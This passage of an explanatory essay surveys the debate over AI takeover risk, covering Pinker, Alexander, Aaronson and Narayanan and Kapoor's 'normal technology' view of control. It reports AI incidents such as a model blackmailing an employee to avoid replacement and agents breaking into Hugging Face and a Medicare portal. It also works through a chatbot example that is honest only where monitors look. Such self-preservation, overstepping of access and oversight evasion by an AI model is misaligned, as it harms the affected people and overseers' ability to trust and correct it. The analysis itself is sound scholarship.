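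The dispute became a public quarrel on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates with an audience vote reward "zingers and gotchas", but stood by his claim that most catastrophe scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered in November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The two are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, observes that both men think the technology is dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

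### Intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker had made much of the case four years earlier in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange on the blog of the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022). He proposed defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." By this definition, nobody can say how intelligent a behaviour is without knowing its goal. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose superintelligence.

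The definition also separates intelligence from motive. Pinker wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system. Natural selection gave humans many goals, including comfort, curiosity, power and the well-being of their families. An engineer who wants a machine that translates or empties dishwashers well has no reason to give it those goals. Pinker complained that people who treat intelligence as a superpower imagine that a tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

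The 2026 open letter restates the part about intelligence. As Alexander quotes it, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull humans, smart humans and finally an omniscient machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

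This argument makes one claim about the limits of intelligence and another about where goals come from. The claim about goals could be true even if the claim about limits is false, and Pinker and Alexander's dispute over the argument has mostly been about the limits.

### A faster Einstein

In 2022, Aaronson tried to show that superintelligence is at least possible. His example was an AI system that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. If nothing else worked, it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, and thousands of copies that could talk to one another. If such a group would plainly outthink humanity, whether anyone can build it is a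 question for engineers, not philosophers, and Aaronson did not claim to know the answer.

Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many other areas. In the early 1950s Einstein held that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster machine would give the same impractical advice in seconds. Pinker also argued that raw speed does little for a search whose difficulty grows exponentially. Suppose that writing down a scientific theory takes a series of yes-or-no choices, so that each extra choice doubles the number of candidates. A computer that becomes a thousand times faster can check about a thousand times as many candidates, which allows for only ten more choices because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that could search every theory of 20 choices can now search every theory of 30, which is still far short of what it needs if the true theory takes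 200.

Aaronson rightly called this a "switcheroo". In the thought experiment, the machine already has Einstein's knack for finding short cuts through the possible theories before it is made faster. Einstein took ten years to get from special to general relativity, and a machine following the same route a thousand times faster would take less than four days.

Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. He is right that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because particle accelerators, wet labs and clinical trials produce data only as fast as physical processes allow. If a drug needs four years of thinking and six years of trials, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the four years to a day and a half. The project still takes about six years instead of ten, so it speeds up by a factor of only about 1.7.

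The need for experiments slows some routes to a takeover much more than others, so how reassuring it is depends on what an AI system would need to find out. Mathematics requires no laboratory, and Alexander cites an unreleased OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A program can also test a software attack on a copy of its target in seconds. But a new weapon or kind of factory would need physical trials, which take time and which people might notice. The need for experiments gives no reason to think that an AI system wouldn't want to take over.

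### One ability or many

People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence, and Pinker has long defended its use in studying differences between people. So the blogger Sarah Constantin asked whether *g* might measure something that extends well beyond the human range. Aaronson published Pinker's answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* in July 2022.

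Pinker wrote that *g* is "completely irrelevant" to AI. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody designs a new car by imagining a rating far above the top of the scale. If superintelligence just meant a very high IQ score, he argued, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. Pinker suggested that "superintelligence" is like Superman's "superpower". Some machines fly and others see X-rays, but they work in different ways, not through a single highly advanced physiology.

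Aaronson answered that the general-purpose computer can be used to talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, though a nineteenth-century sceptic might reasonably have doubted that one device could do such different tasks. He added that the size of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the human brain, so there is little reason to think it is near the physical limit for intelligence.

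Pinker discussed this again in emails with the political writer Richard Hanania, who had argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Hanania suggested that feeble objections to *g* (general intelligence) may have led its defenders to see intelligence as a single scale for people, animals and machines. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker in the same period describing talk of an AI threat as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI. Pinker says the people who worry start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another.

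In his October 2026 reply, Alexander tries to make the argument without a theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below the human level.

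Alexander then argues that *g* is not unique to humans. Researchers have found something like it in rats and primates, and others have extended similar work to birds. Across generations of AI models, those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

The comparison across AI generations is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. Later models usually have more computing power, data and engineering behind them, so almost any two skills will improve together, just as engines and sound systems have both improved in cars since 1960. Comparing models of the same size and date would be a stricter test. But Alexander also says that these skills often improved without anyone training the models for them specifically. This counts against Pinker's 2022 claim that AI's successes came from ingenuity aimed at one problem at a time.

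In any case, Alexander's argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single ability. If a system surpasses the best humans at planning, programming and persuasion, the people who have to deal with it face the same problem whether those abilities come from separate mechanisms or a common factor.

Pinker's forecasts have also done badly. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts back to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. By 2022 the researcher Gary Marcus had shown that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Asked whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before, Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, and Alexander responds with a chart of its improvement since then.

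These misses are a good reason to discount Pinker's intuitions about what AI won't be able to do. But Pinker had added in 2022 that even a model that made no blunders would not show that human language works like GPT, or that omniscience was near. He could also be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will develop ambitions. Alexander has the stronger argument about capability, but the argument about motive needs a different answer.

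### Where a motive could come from

The usual answer is instrumental convergence. Alignment Forum readers discussing the 2022 exchange under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had spent years in this debate without showing any familiarity with the idea. One thought his remark about alpha males showed that he had not understood the other side's argument. The complaint is fair as far as that remark goes, because the coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch even without a drive to dominate.

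Pinker's own example in November supports the complaint. The essay opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are "too much of an impediment". Pinker presents this as absurd, and as a forecast it may be. But Consensus-1's motive is like that of a builder clearing trees off a site, and nothing in the passage suggests that it enjoys being in charge.

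Pinker's 2022 writing offers a better reply. He objected to scenarios in which someone gives an AI system one "preposterously generic" goal, such as curing cancer, and theorists then worry about the side effects. In his definition of intelligence, attaining a goal is shorthand for pursuing many goals at once and trading them off. A system with the goals of curing cancer, obeying the law and keeping its patients alive will not cure cancer by killing the patients.

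Having several goals helps only if they cover the things people care about. Stuart Russell's point about neglected variables applies to five goals as well as to one, since an optimiser may push anything left out to an extreme. Still, a long list of goals leaves out fewer things, and a system with many competing aims has less reason to risk everything for one of them. The aims of the systems companies now sell look much more like a long list than a single quantity to maximise.

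Training can give a system a goal that nobody chose, as it did with the CoinRun agent. Pinker's account of goals is weakest here, because he writes as though engineers choose a system's goals the way they choose what a dishwasher does. Even if a goal must come from outside the system, it may be one that nobody intended. According to Robbins, Alexander's case against Pinker includes the claim that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend.

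Robbins also reports that Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether AI would have the opportunity to take over. Pinker sees AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over power voluntarily. This dependence does protect people today, because an AI system that destroyed its suppliers would soon stop running. The protection weakens as machines take over more of the supply chain, and it does not work against a system that gains control and keeps its suppliers alive.

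### Would a general intelligence obey an absurd command?

Pinker, the most prominent critic of the takeover argument, treats intelligence and goals as separate. He argues that no goal is stupid in itself, so no amount of intelligence will produce or correct one. Bostrom, one of the founders of the takeover argument, makes nearly the same claim in his orthogonality thesis. Other critics think intelligence and goals are so closely connected that a truly intelligent system could not go on pursuing a ruinous goal.

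The philosopher Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford, defend this view. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the very idea of a rogue AI contains a contradiction. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The fear is of a system that pursues a harmless request so single-mindedly that it treats any action, however ruinous, as a means to it.
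2. Systems that execute a goal literally do exist, but they live in closed worlds. A chess engine only ever meets legal positions, and never has to consider whether the game is worth winning.
3. To become general, a system must cope with situations that nobody anticipated when building it.
4. Coping with such situations includes noticing when events have made a plan absurd, and going back to question the command.
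5. So a system general enough to threaten humanity would not carry out a ruinous command mindlessly, and a system that did carry it out would not be general.

Archer and Suhendra say that today's language models fall short of general intelligence in this way. They call the models "plot extenders" because they continue a story from the material they are given and can't experience the story itself as having become absurd. They think a body or tools would not change this, because the system would still interpret every surprise as part of the story. An Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced, and OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Archer and Suhendra attribute both incidents to the limits of the models' generality, not to rebellion.

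Archer and Suhendra may be right about what was happening inside those models, but that doesn't make the models safe. If a system breaks into a company's servers because that is how the story continues, the company has the same problem as if the system had wanted to get in. Archer and Suhendra themselves describe models that have increasingly general capacities and can't question their own plans, which is the kind of system that people who fear a takeover warn about. They decline to call these models generally intelligent, but a system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. They do accept that AI poses other kinds of risk.

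The step from generality to questioning commands has another difficulty. Archer and Suhendra say that when people step back and reconsider, the plans they end up with become their own, and they become responsible for them in a way they were not while carrying out somebody else's. This describes a thoughtful adult well, but in an AI system it would be close to a loss of control, because a system that has made its plans its own no longer simply does what its makers want. It might reject an order to shut down as well as an order to turn the world into paperclips. Reflection would rule out stupid goals at most, and people have arrived at terrible goals through reflection.

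The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more careful version of the case in a paper on orthogonality. They argue that the takeover argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will outstrip humanity and escape its control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end. An argument whose main term changes meaning partway through is invalid, even if each part sounds plausible.

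The argument that AI could take over has a problem whichever meaning of "intelligence" it uses consistently. If the word means general intelligence, a superintelligent system can think about its ends as well as its means, and it is no longer obvious that it would keep just any goal. The instrumental meaning leaves the orthogonality thesis intact, but proponents then have to show that skill at finding means would be enough to defeat humanity.

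A defender of the takeover argument should use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, as Bostrom does, and then show that this kind of intelligence is enough for a takeover. If a system is good at finding means in persuasion, programming, finance and engineering, it is hard to see what else it would need in a conflict with people. Thinking about ends is also partly a skill. A system could write an excellent essay on whether its goal was worthwhile, as a law student can argue either side of a case, and then keep pursuing the goal as before. Müller and Cannon are right that people state the argument loosely, but it can be made more precise. To defeat the more precise version, they would have to show that no system can be so broadly capable unless its reflections also change what it pursues.

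### Understanding an intention and caring about it

The standard reply to all these arguments is that a system can know what people meant without being motivated to do it. A con artist, for example, has to understand very well what the victim wants, but uses that knowledge to cheat them. Similarly, people who know that a sweet tooth evolved because it led their ancestors to calories still drink diet cola, which has almost none.

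Take the online shop whose chatbot closes as many complaints as it can. Suppose that dealing honestly with a customer earns one point and that wearing the customer down earns three, because it is quicker. The managers read one conversation in every ten and take away 30 points if they find that the chatbot has worn somebody down. Over ten conversations:

| What the chatbot does | Points |
|---|---|
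| Deals honestly with everyone | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Wears everyone down | 10 × 3 − 30 = 0 |
| Is honest only in the conversation the managers will read | 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 |

A chatbot that can't tell which conversation its managers will read scores highest by being honest with every customer, but if it understands the managers well enough to predict where they will look, it can score higher by cheating nine customers out of ten. It then knows more about what the managers want and serves them worse, because the added understanding improves its predictions without changing how it is scored.

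The reply refutes the claim that rogue AI is a contradiction. It also refutes an argument from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, if that argument is taken to show that AI will be safe. Pinker wrote that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so a brilliant AI would not wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. He was right about this, because any system able to convert the planet into paperclips would know that the person who ordered paperclips did not want that. Stories about a genie that takes wishes too literally are therefore a poor guide to very capable machines. But the stronger forms of the takeover argument don't depend on the machine misunderstanding anyone. The deceptive system that Bostrom describes behaves well because it knows what people hope to see.

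The reply shows that caring does not follow from understanding, but not that the two are unrelated in practice. A language model receives its task in words, and its makers reward it for doing what people meant, so the training that teaches it to read an intention may also teach it to act on that intention. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, goes further. He rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis in favour of what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals can be separated, but that somebody usually has to make an effort to do so.

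Aaronson cites human history as evidence. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and credits it with helping to end slavery and widen empathy. In the Second World War, he says, the more moral side attracted the better scientists. He admits that some Nazis held doctorates and professorships, but thinks that most were mediocrities, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. He responds to the idea that an AI system could master all of moral philosophy and never use it to question its goal of making paperclips: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

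This argument is persuasive as a correction to careless talk about random goals, but less so as a forecast. Education works on people who already have a capacity for sympathy, and the Allies' scientists had moral feelings before they learned physics. One of Aaronson's commenters illustrated this with a character who has learned moral lessons only as facts to cross-reference. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on human writing gives a machine anything like sympathy, or only facts about it.

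The version of the objection that survives criticism is close to what Pinker said about goals in 2022 and does not depend on his claims about the limits of intelligence. Intelligence alone does not give a system a motive, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain where the motive would come from and why it would be strong and long-term enough to make fighting humanity worthwhile. Instrumental convergence partly answers this, but it requires a final goal to start from, and Gallow's results show how much depends on which goal that is. The objection therefore puts a burden of proof on people who are nearly certain of disaster, but it does not support near-certainty of safety, which would also require knowing what goals training produces.

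## The view that AI is a normal technology people can keep in control of

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay safe from AI without first finding out what goals training produces. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades. They present their forecast as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and leave military AI out of the analysis.

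### Two places to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of takeover as a causal chain in which AI systems become more capable, greater capability brings them power, and power leads to a loss of human control. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so people have to break the chain at one of the two later steps.

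Alignment researchers tend to doubt that anyone can keep an extremely capable system from gaining power, so they work on its goals to keep it from using that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment too brittle to rely on, but they think people can limit how much power a system gets. Similarly, a bank that can't verify its clerks' honesty doesn't let any of them move large sums alone.

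The risk from an AI system can be written as *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that it gains dangerous power and *q* is the chance that it would then use that power against people. With made-up numbers, *q* might be 0.5 if nobody can check the system's goals. Safeguards that hold *p* to 0.01 would still reduce the risk to 0.005, or 1 in 200. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would get past any safeguard puts *p* close to 1. The risk is then close to *q*, and only better goals can reduce it. Most of the argument over the normal technology view is about whether *p* can stay small as AI becomes more capable.

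### Why they expect power to come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often conflate: inventing new AI methods, building applications that use them, and adopting those applications. A new method can appear suddenly, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work.

The main precedent for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, which also meant reorganising the work and changing how they hired and trained people.

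Applications are slow to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because it was unsafe to let cars that drove badly practise on millions of public journeys. Hospitals had a related problem with a tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the problem.

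This matters to the question of takeover because an AI system would get much of its power from people who give it work. If they do so slowly, and start with less important work, they have time to notice what is wrong with the system.

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the group that wrote *AI 2027*, including Scott Alexander. They argue that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. Good sepsis predictors still don't exist, they say, but one survey found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Answering a similar claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that such figures can include chores like transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association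 survey, only about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the average doctor will adopt AI slowly, but average adoption matters less for takeover than for productivity, because a single careless organisation could give a dangerous system the access it needs. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the barriers that slow hospitals, and Narayanan and Kapoor left out the armed forces.

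### People with AI, or AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, though discussions of superintelligence usually compare it with unaided humans. Like Grace, they attribute human power to accumulated knowledge and tools, and they add that modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology. Better AI also makes its users more capable, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it.

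They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a human partner can hardly improve on the computer's move. But they think few real tasks are like this. Where speed does matter, as in parts of running a nuclear reactor, they think engineers can automate only the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay written in reply, objects that the comparison is true almost by definition, because it credits the human with whatever the AI adds. The essay notes that Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, though by its estimate the human partner had stopped helping around 2013. It adds that speed doesn't explain every such defeat, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's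 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which reached about 90 percent accuracy after human methods had stalled at about 40 percent.

The comparison also assumes that the AI acts in the human's interest. Other AI systems can help a company deal with a misaligned one only if they are trustworthy and roughly as capable. If all the leading models are trained in similar ways, they may share the same fault.

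### Safeguards that do not rely on good goals

Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for two extremes, leaving safety to the model's own judgement and having a person approve everything the model does. A model often lacks the context needed to judge what is harmful. For example, if it is asked to write a persuasive email, it can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Human approval of every step removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves steps without checking them or loses business to a less careful rival.

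Narayanan and Kapoor point to many established ways of controlling AI that fall between these extremes. Companies can audit a system before and during use, monitor it and call in a person when something looks wrong, limit its access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, just as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines.

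This view also relies on how organisations come to trust a technology. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system that took commands so literally would fail long before anyone gave it control of something important.

This is a good answer to the simple version of the paperclip story, but it doesn't address the system Bostrom described, which passes its early tests because it understands them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it an engineering problem, though that doesn't show that engineers will solve it in time. They note that defenders can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and add further barriers in case a test fails. They also say that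 the value of examining internals depends on how well researchers learn to interpret them.

Safeguards also work only if companies use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to happen mainly through market forces, backed by regulation, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media was different because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Market forces therefore discourage failures that people can see and attribute. Justin Cappos, a professor at NYU Tandon, is more pessimistic. He says in the school's *What Went Wrong* that competition leaves companies with little incentive to impose safety controls on their own.

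### Is the risk "speculative"?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They consider a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on choices that nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is like the asteroid, since further study might show that the assumptions behind the paperclip story don't hold for real systems.

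The distinction is hard to maintain. Research may well show how a certain kind of model behaves, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that whether a catastrophe follows also depends on what companies build and how they use it. The AI Futures Project adds that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. Uncertainty about whether a danger is real also doesn't justify acting as if it weren't. The project compares the argument to early 2020, when some people dismissed the prediction of a coronavirus pandemic because it still rested on unproven assumptions.

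Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens. They object to measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies. Such restrictions might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they would concentrate power and leave defenders with worse tools. These drawbacks are real, and someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely but possible still has to weigh them.

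### How two predictions have fared

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. These abilities matter for control because a system that could foresee its overseers' moves or talk them into anything would get around many safeguards.

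Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that world events involve so much chance that no amount of thinking can make forecasts much more accurate than those of good human forecasters. In their guide to "AI as Normal Technology", they added that more computing power does not give a decisive advantage in forecasting, as it does in chess. The AI Futures Project agreed that accuracy has a limit but saw no reason to put it at the human level. It argued that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have picked professional pundits, yet researchers later found "superforecasters" who did better, and then ways of combining forecasts that did better still.

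Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a suitable test. It compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score against the professionals in each round, where zero would be a tie and a negative number means that the bots did worse:

| Round | Bots' score | Statistically significant? |
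|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a *p*-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten human professionals beat every bot.

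De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Earlier in the year, *AI is Not Normal Technology* had cited the institute's projection that this would happen by mid-2027. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the result, but a year before he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

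*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, relying partly on what company founders said. One told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A trader making only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, so luck is a poor explanation for any one trader. But luck is harder to rule out when many people trade on these markets and Alexander heard from the winners. Profits are also evidence only that a bot can beat the other people betting, many of whom are amateurs, and not that it can beat a trained team.

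The forecasting prediction has narrowly held so far, because AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them. The bots were losing badly when the essay appeared, and nothing in it would have led a reader to expect a near tie within 18 months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that trained people are close to the limit of forecasting, the bots should now level off rather than pull clearly ahead over the next few rounds. The comparison is also getting harder to make, because top human forecasters already use AI for research.

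The evidence on persuasion is much thinner, and the prediction remains largely untested. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats the prediction as already failing and cites a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But participants lost nothing by changing their minds, and the prediction is about people acting against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint about earlier tests, in which the most participants could lose was a £20 bonus for charity. The reply also mentions people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are serious and do involve people's own interests, but they don't compare AI with a skilled human manipulator.

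### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view after several incidents in which AI agents under test escaped their limits and attacked outside systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published on 14 September, they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others. And they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model.

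The last of these concessions weakens the original argument the most. A year earlier, the guide had made it central to the thesis that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so society would have many chances to step in. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test does so before application or adoption, and before any hospital or bank has decided to trust it.

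Kapoor and Narayanan have also become less relaxed about control. In the guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now write that control is not a solved problem, and that it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can happen. They still think an extra dollar does more good when spent on control than on alignment, and say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want funding for research and usable tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools.

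They say their continuity hypothesis has held up, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. The agents in the 2026 incidents were bad at hiding what they had done, the public found out, and the reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. This is real evidence against the view that the first failure will leave no chance to recover. It fits Nielsen's point that people usually make technology safe by fixing what goes wrong.

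The record of agents caught misbehaving is weaker evidence than it may look, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in it. Gradual progress also helps only if there is time to react. Suppose that an agent caught today would have to become about a thousand times more capable to threaten humanity, which is ten doublings. Institutions would have ten years to respond if capability doubled every year, but only two and a half if it doubled every three months, even though the agents' failures would be just as visible.

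### Korman's case for ordinary security

Some security specialists think even the revised view gives too much credit to people who fear a takeover. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) argues that the danger is mundane and can be understood without a theory of superintelligence. His example is an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare data portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by writing to Medicare's public email inbox.

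Korman then criticizes the people he calls "doomers". He says they warn about slow progress on alignment, which they regard as the only thing that can save anyone, rather than about poor security at AI companies. In his account, they imagine a machine intelligent enough to get past any security control, so by definition security can't contain it. Korman thinks this belief discourages precautions that would work on existing systems, and concludes that the doomers "are the risk".

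He is right that defining superintelligence as something no control can stop does not show that anyone will build it, or that the next few generations of AI will be anything like it. A company would be making a mistake if it neglected access controls because they would not stop a superintelligence.

But Korman's charge doesn't fit everyone who fears a takeover. The AI Futures Project calls control an important part of a safety plan, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share much of Korman's diagnosis, credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on companies after the incidents. They also reject the idea that decades-old security methods are enough. Unlike an ordinary program, a capable agent may look for a new way around each barrier it meets, so the people guarding it have to expect attempts nobody has seen before.

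### A technology that acts and improves itself

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that electricity is the wrong comparison. A dynamo does nothing until somebody connects it to a machine, and it never designs a better dynamo. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that every earlier general-purpose technology gave people better tools for acting on the world, while AI can itself act on the world after only a brief request. The journalist Derek Thompson makes the point about self-improvement in a 2026 article, where he writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

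The AI Futures Project disagrees with this view mainly about AI self-improvement. If AI systems can do AI research, they can produce better systems, which then do the research faster. In 2025, the group expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years. The loop would run inside AI companies, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold it back. The group also does not accept that learning from the real world has to take decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may be due more to how inefficiently those systems learned than to the difficulty of driving.

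The AI Futures Project argues that safeguards are useful while AI is near the human level but stop working after that. It compares ordinary security to a good password, which is enough to stop a common criminal but not a national intelligence service. Intelligence agencies use more than passwords to protect themselves. They also try to make sure that their own staff are not working for the enemy, which is their version of alignment.

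Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. However many times it rewrote its own design, it would still need data that only experiments can supply, permission from regulators, and customers willing to change how they work. They therefore do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

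The answer is convincing for medicines, factories and most of the economy, but less so where an agent can do harm without anyone's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan now make this point about cyberattacks, which they single out because agents can carry them out autonomously. They want to treat cyber, biological and military risks as specific dangers, each with its own defences, rather than assume that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

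The AI Futures Project also objects that a superintelligent system could help remove the outside limits, for instance by influencing the officials who impose them. Whether it could depends largely on how persuasive AI becomes, so much of the argument depends on the less tested of the two predictions. If AI turns out to be no better than a skilled lobbyist at getting people to act against their interests, regulators and customers will go on limiting what it can do, but if it turns out to be much better, it could persuade them to lift those limits.

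Both camps expect continuous progress, but they disagree about its pace. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* group thinks progress will speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something closer to the steady yearly gains that followed earlier inventions. Their case for relying on safeguards holds only if progress keeps to that slower pace or safeguards improve as fast as the systems they guard.

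## The argument from human creativity

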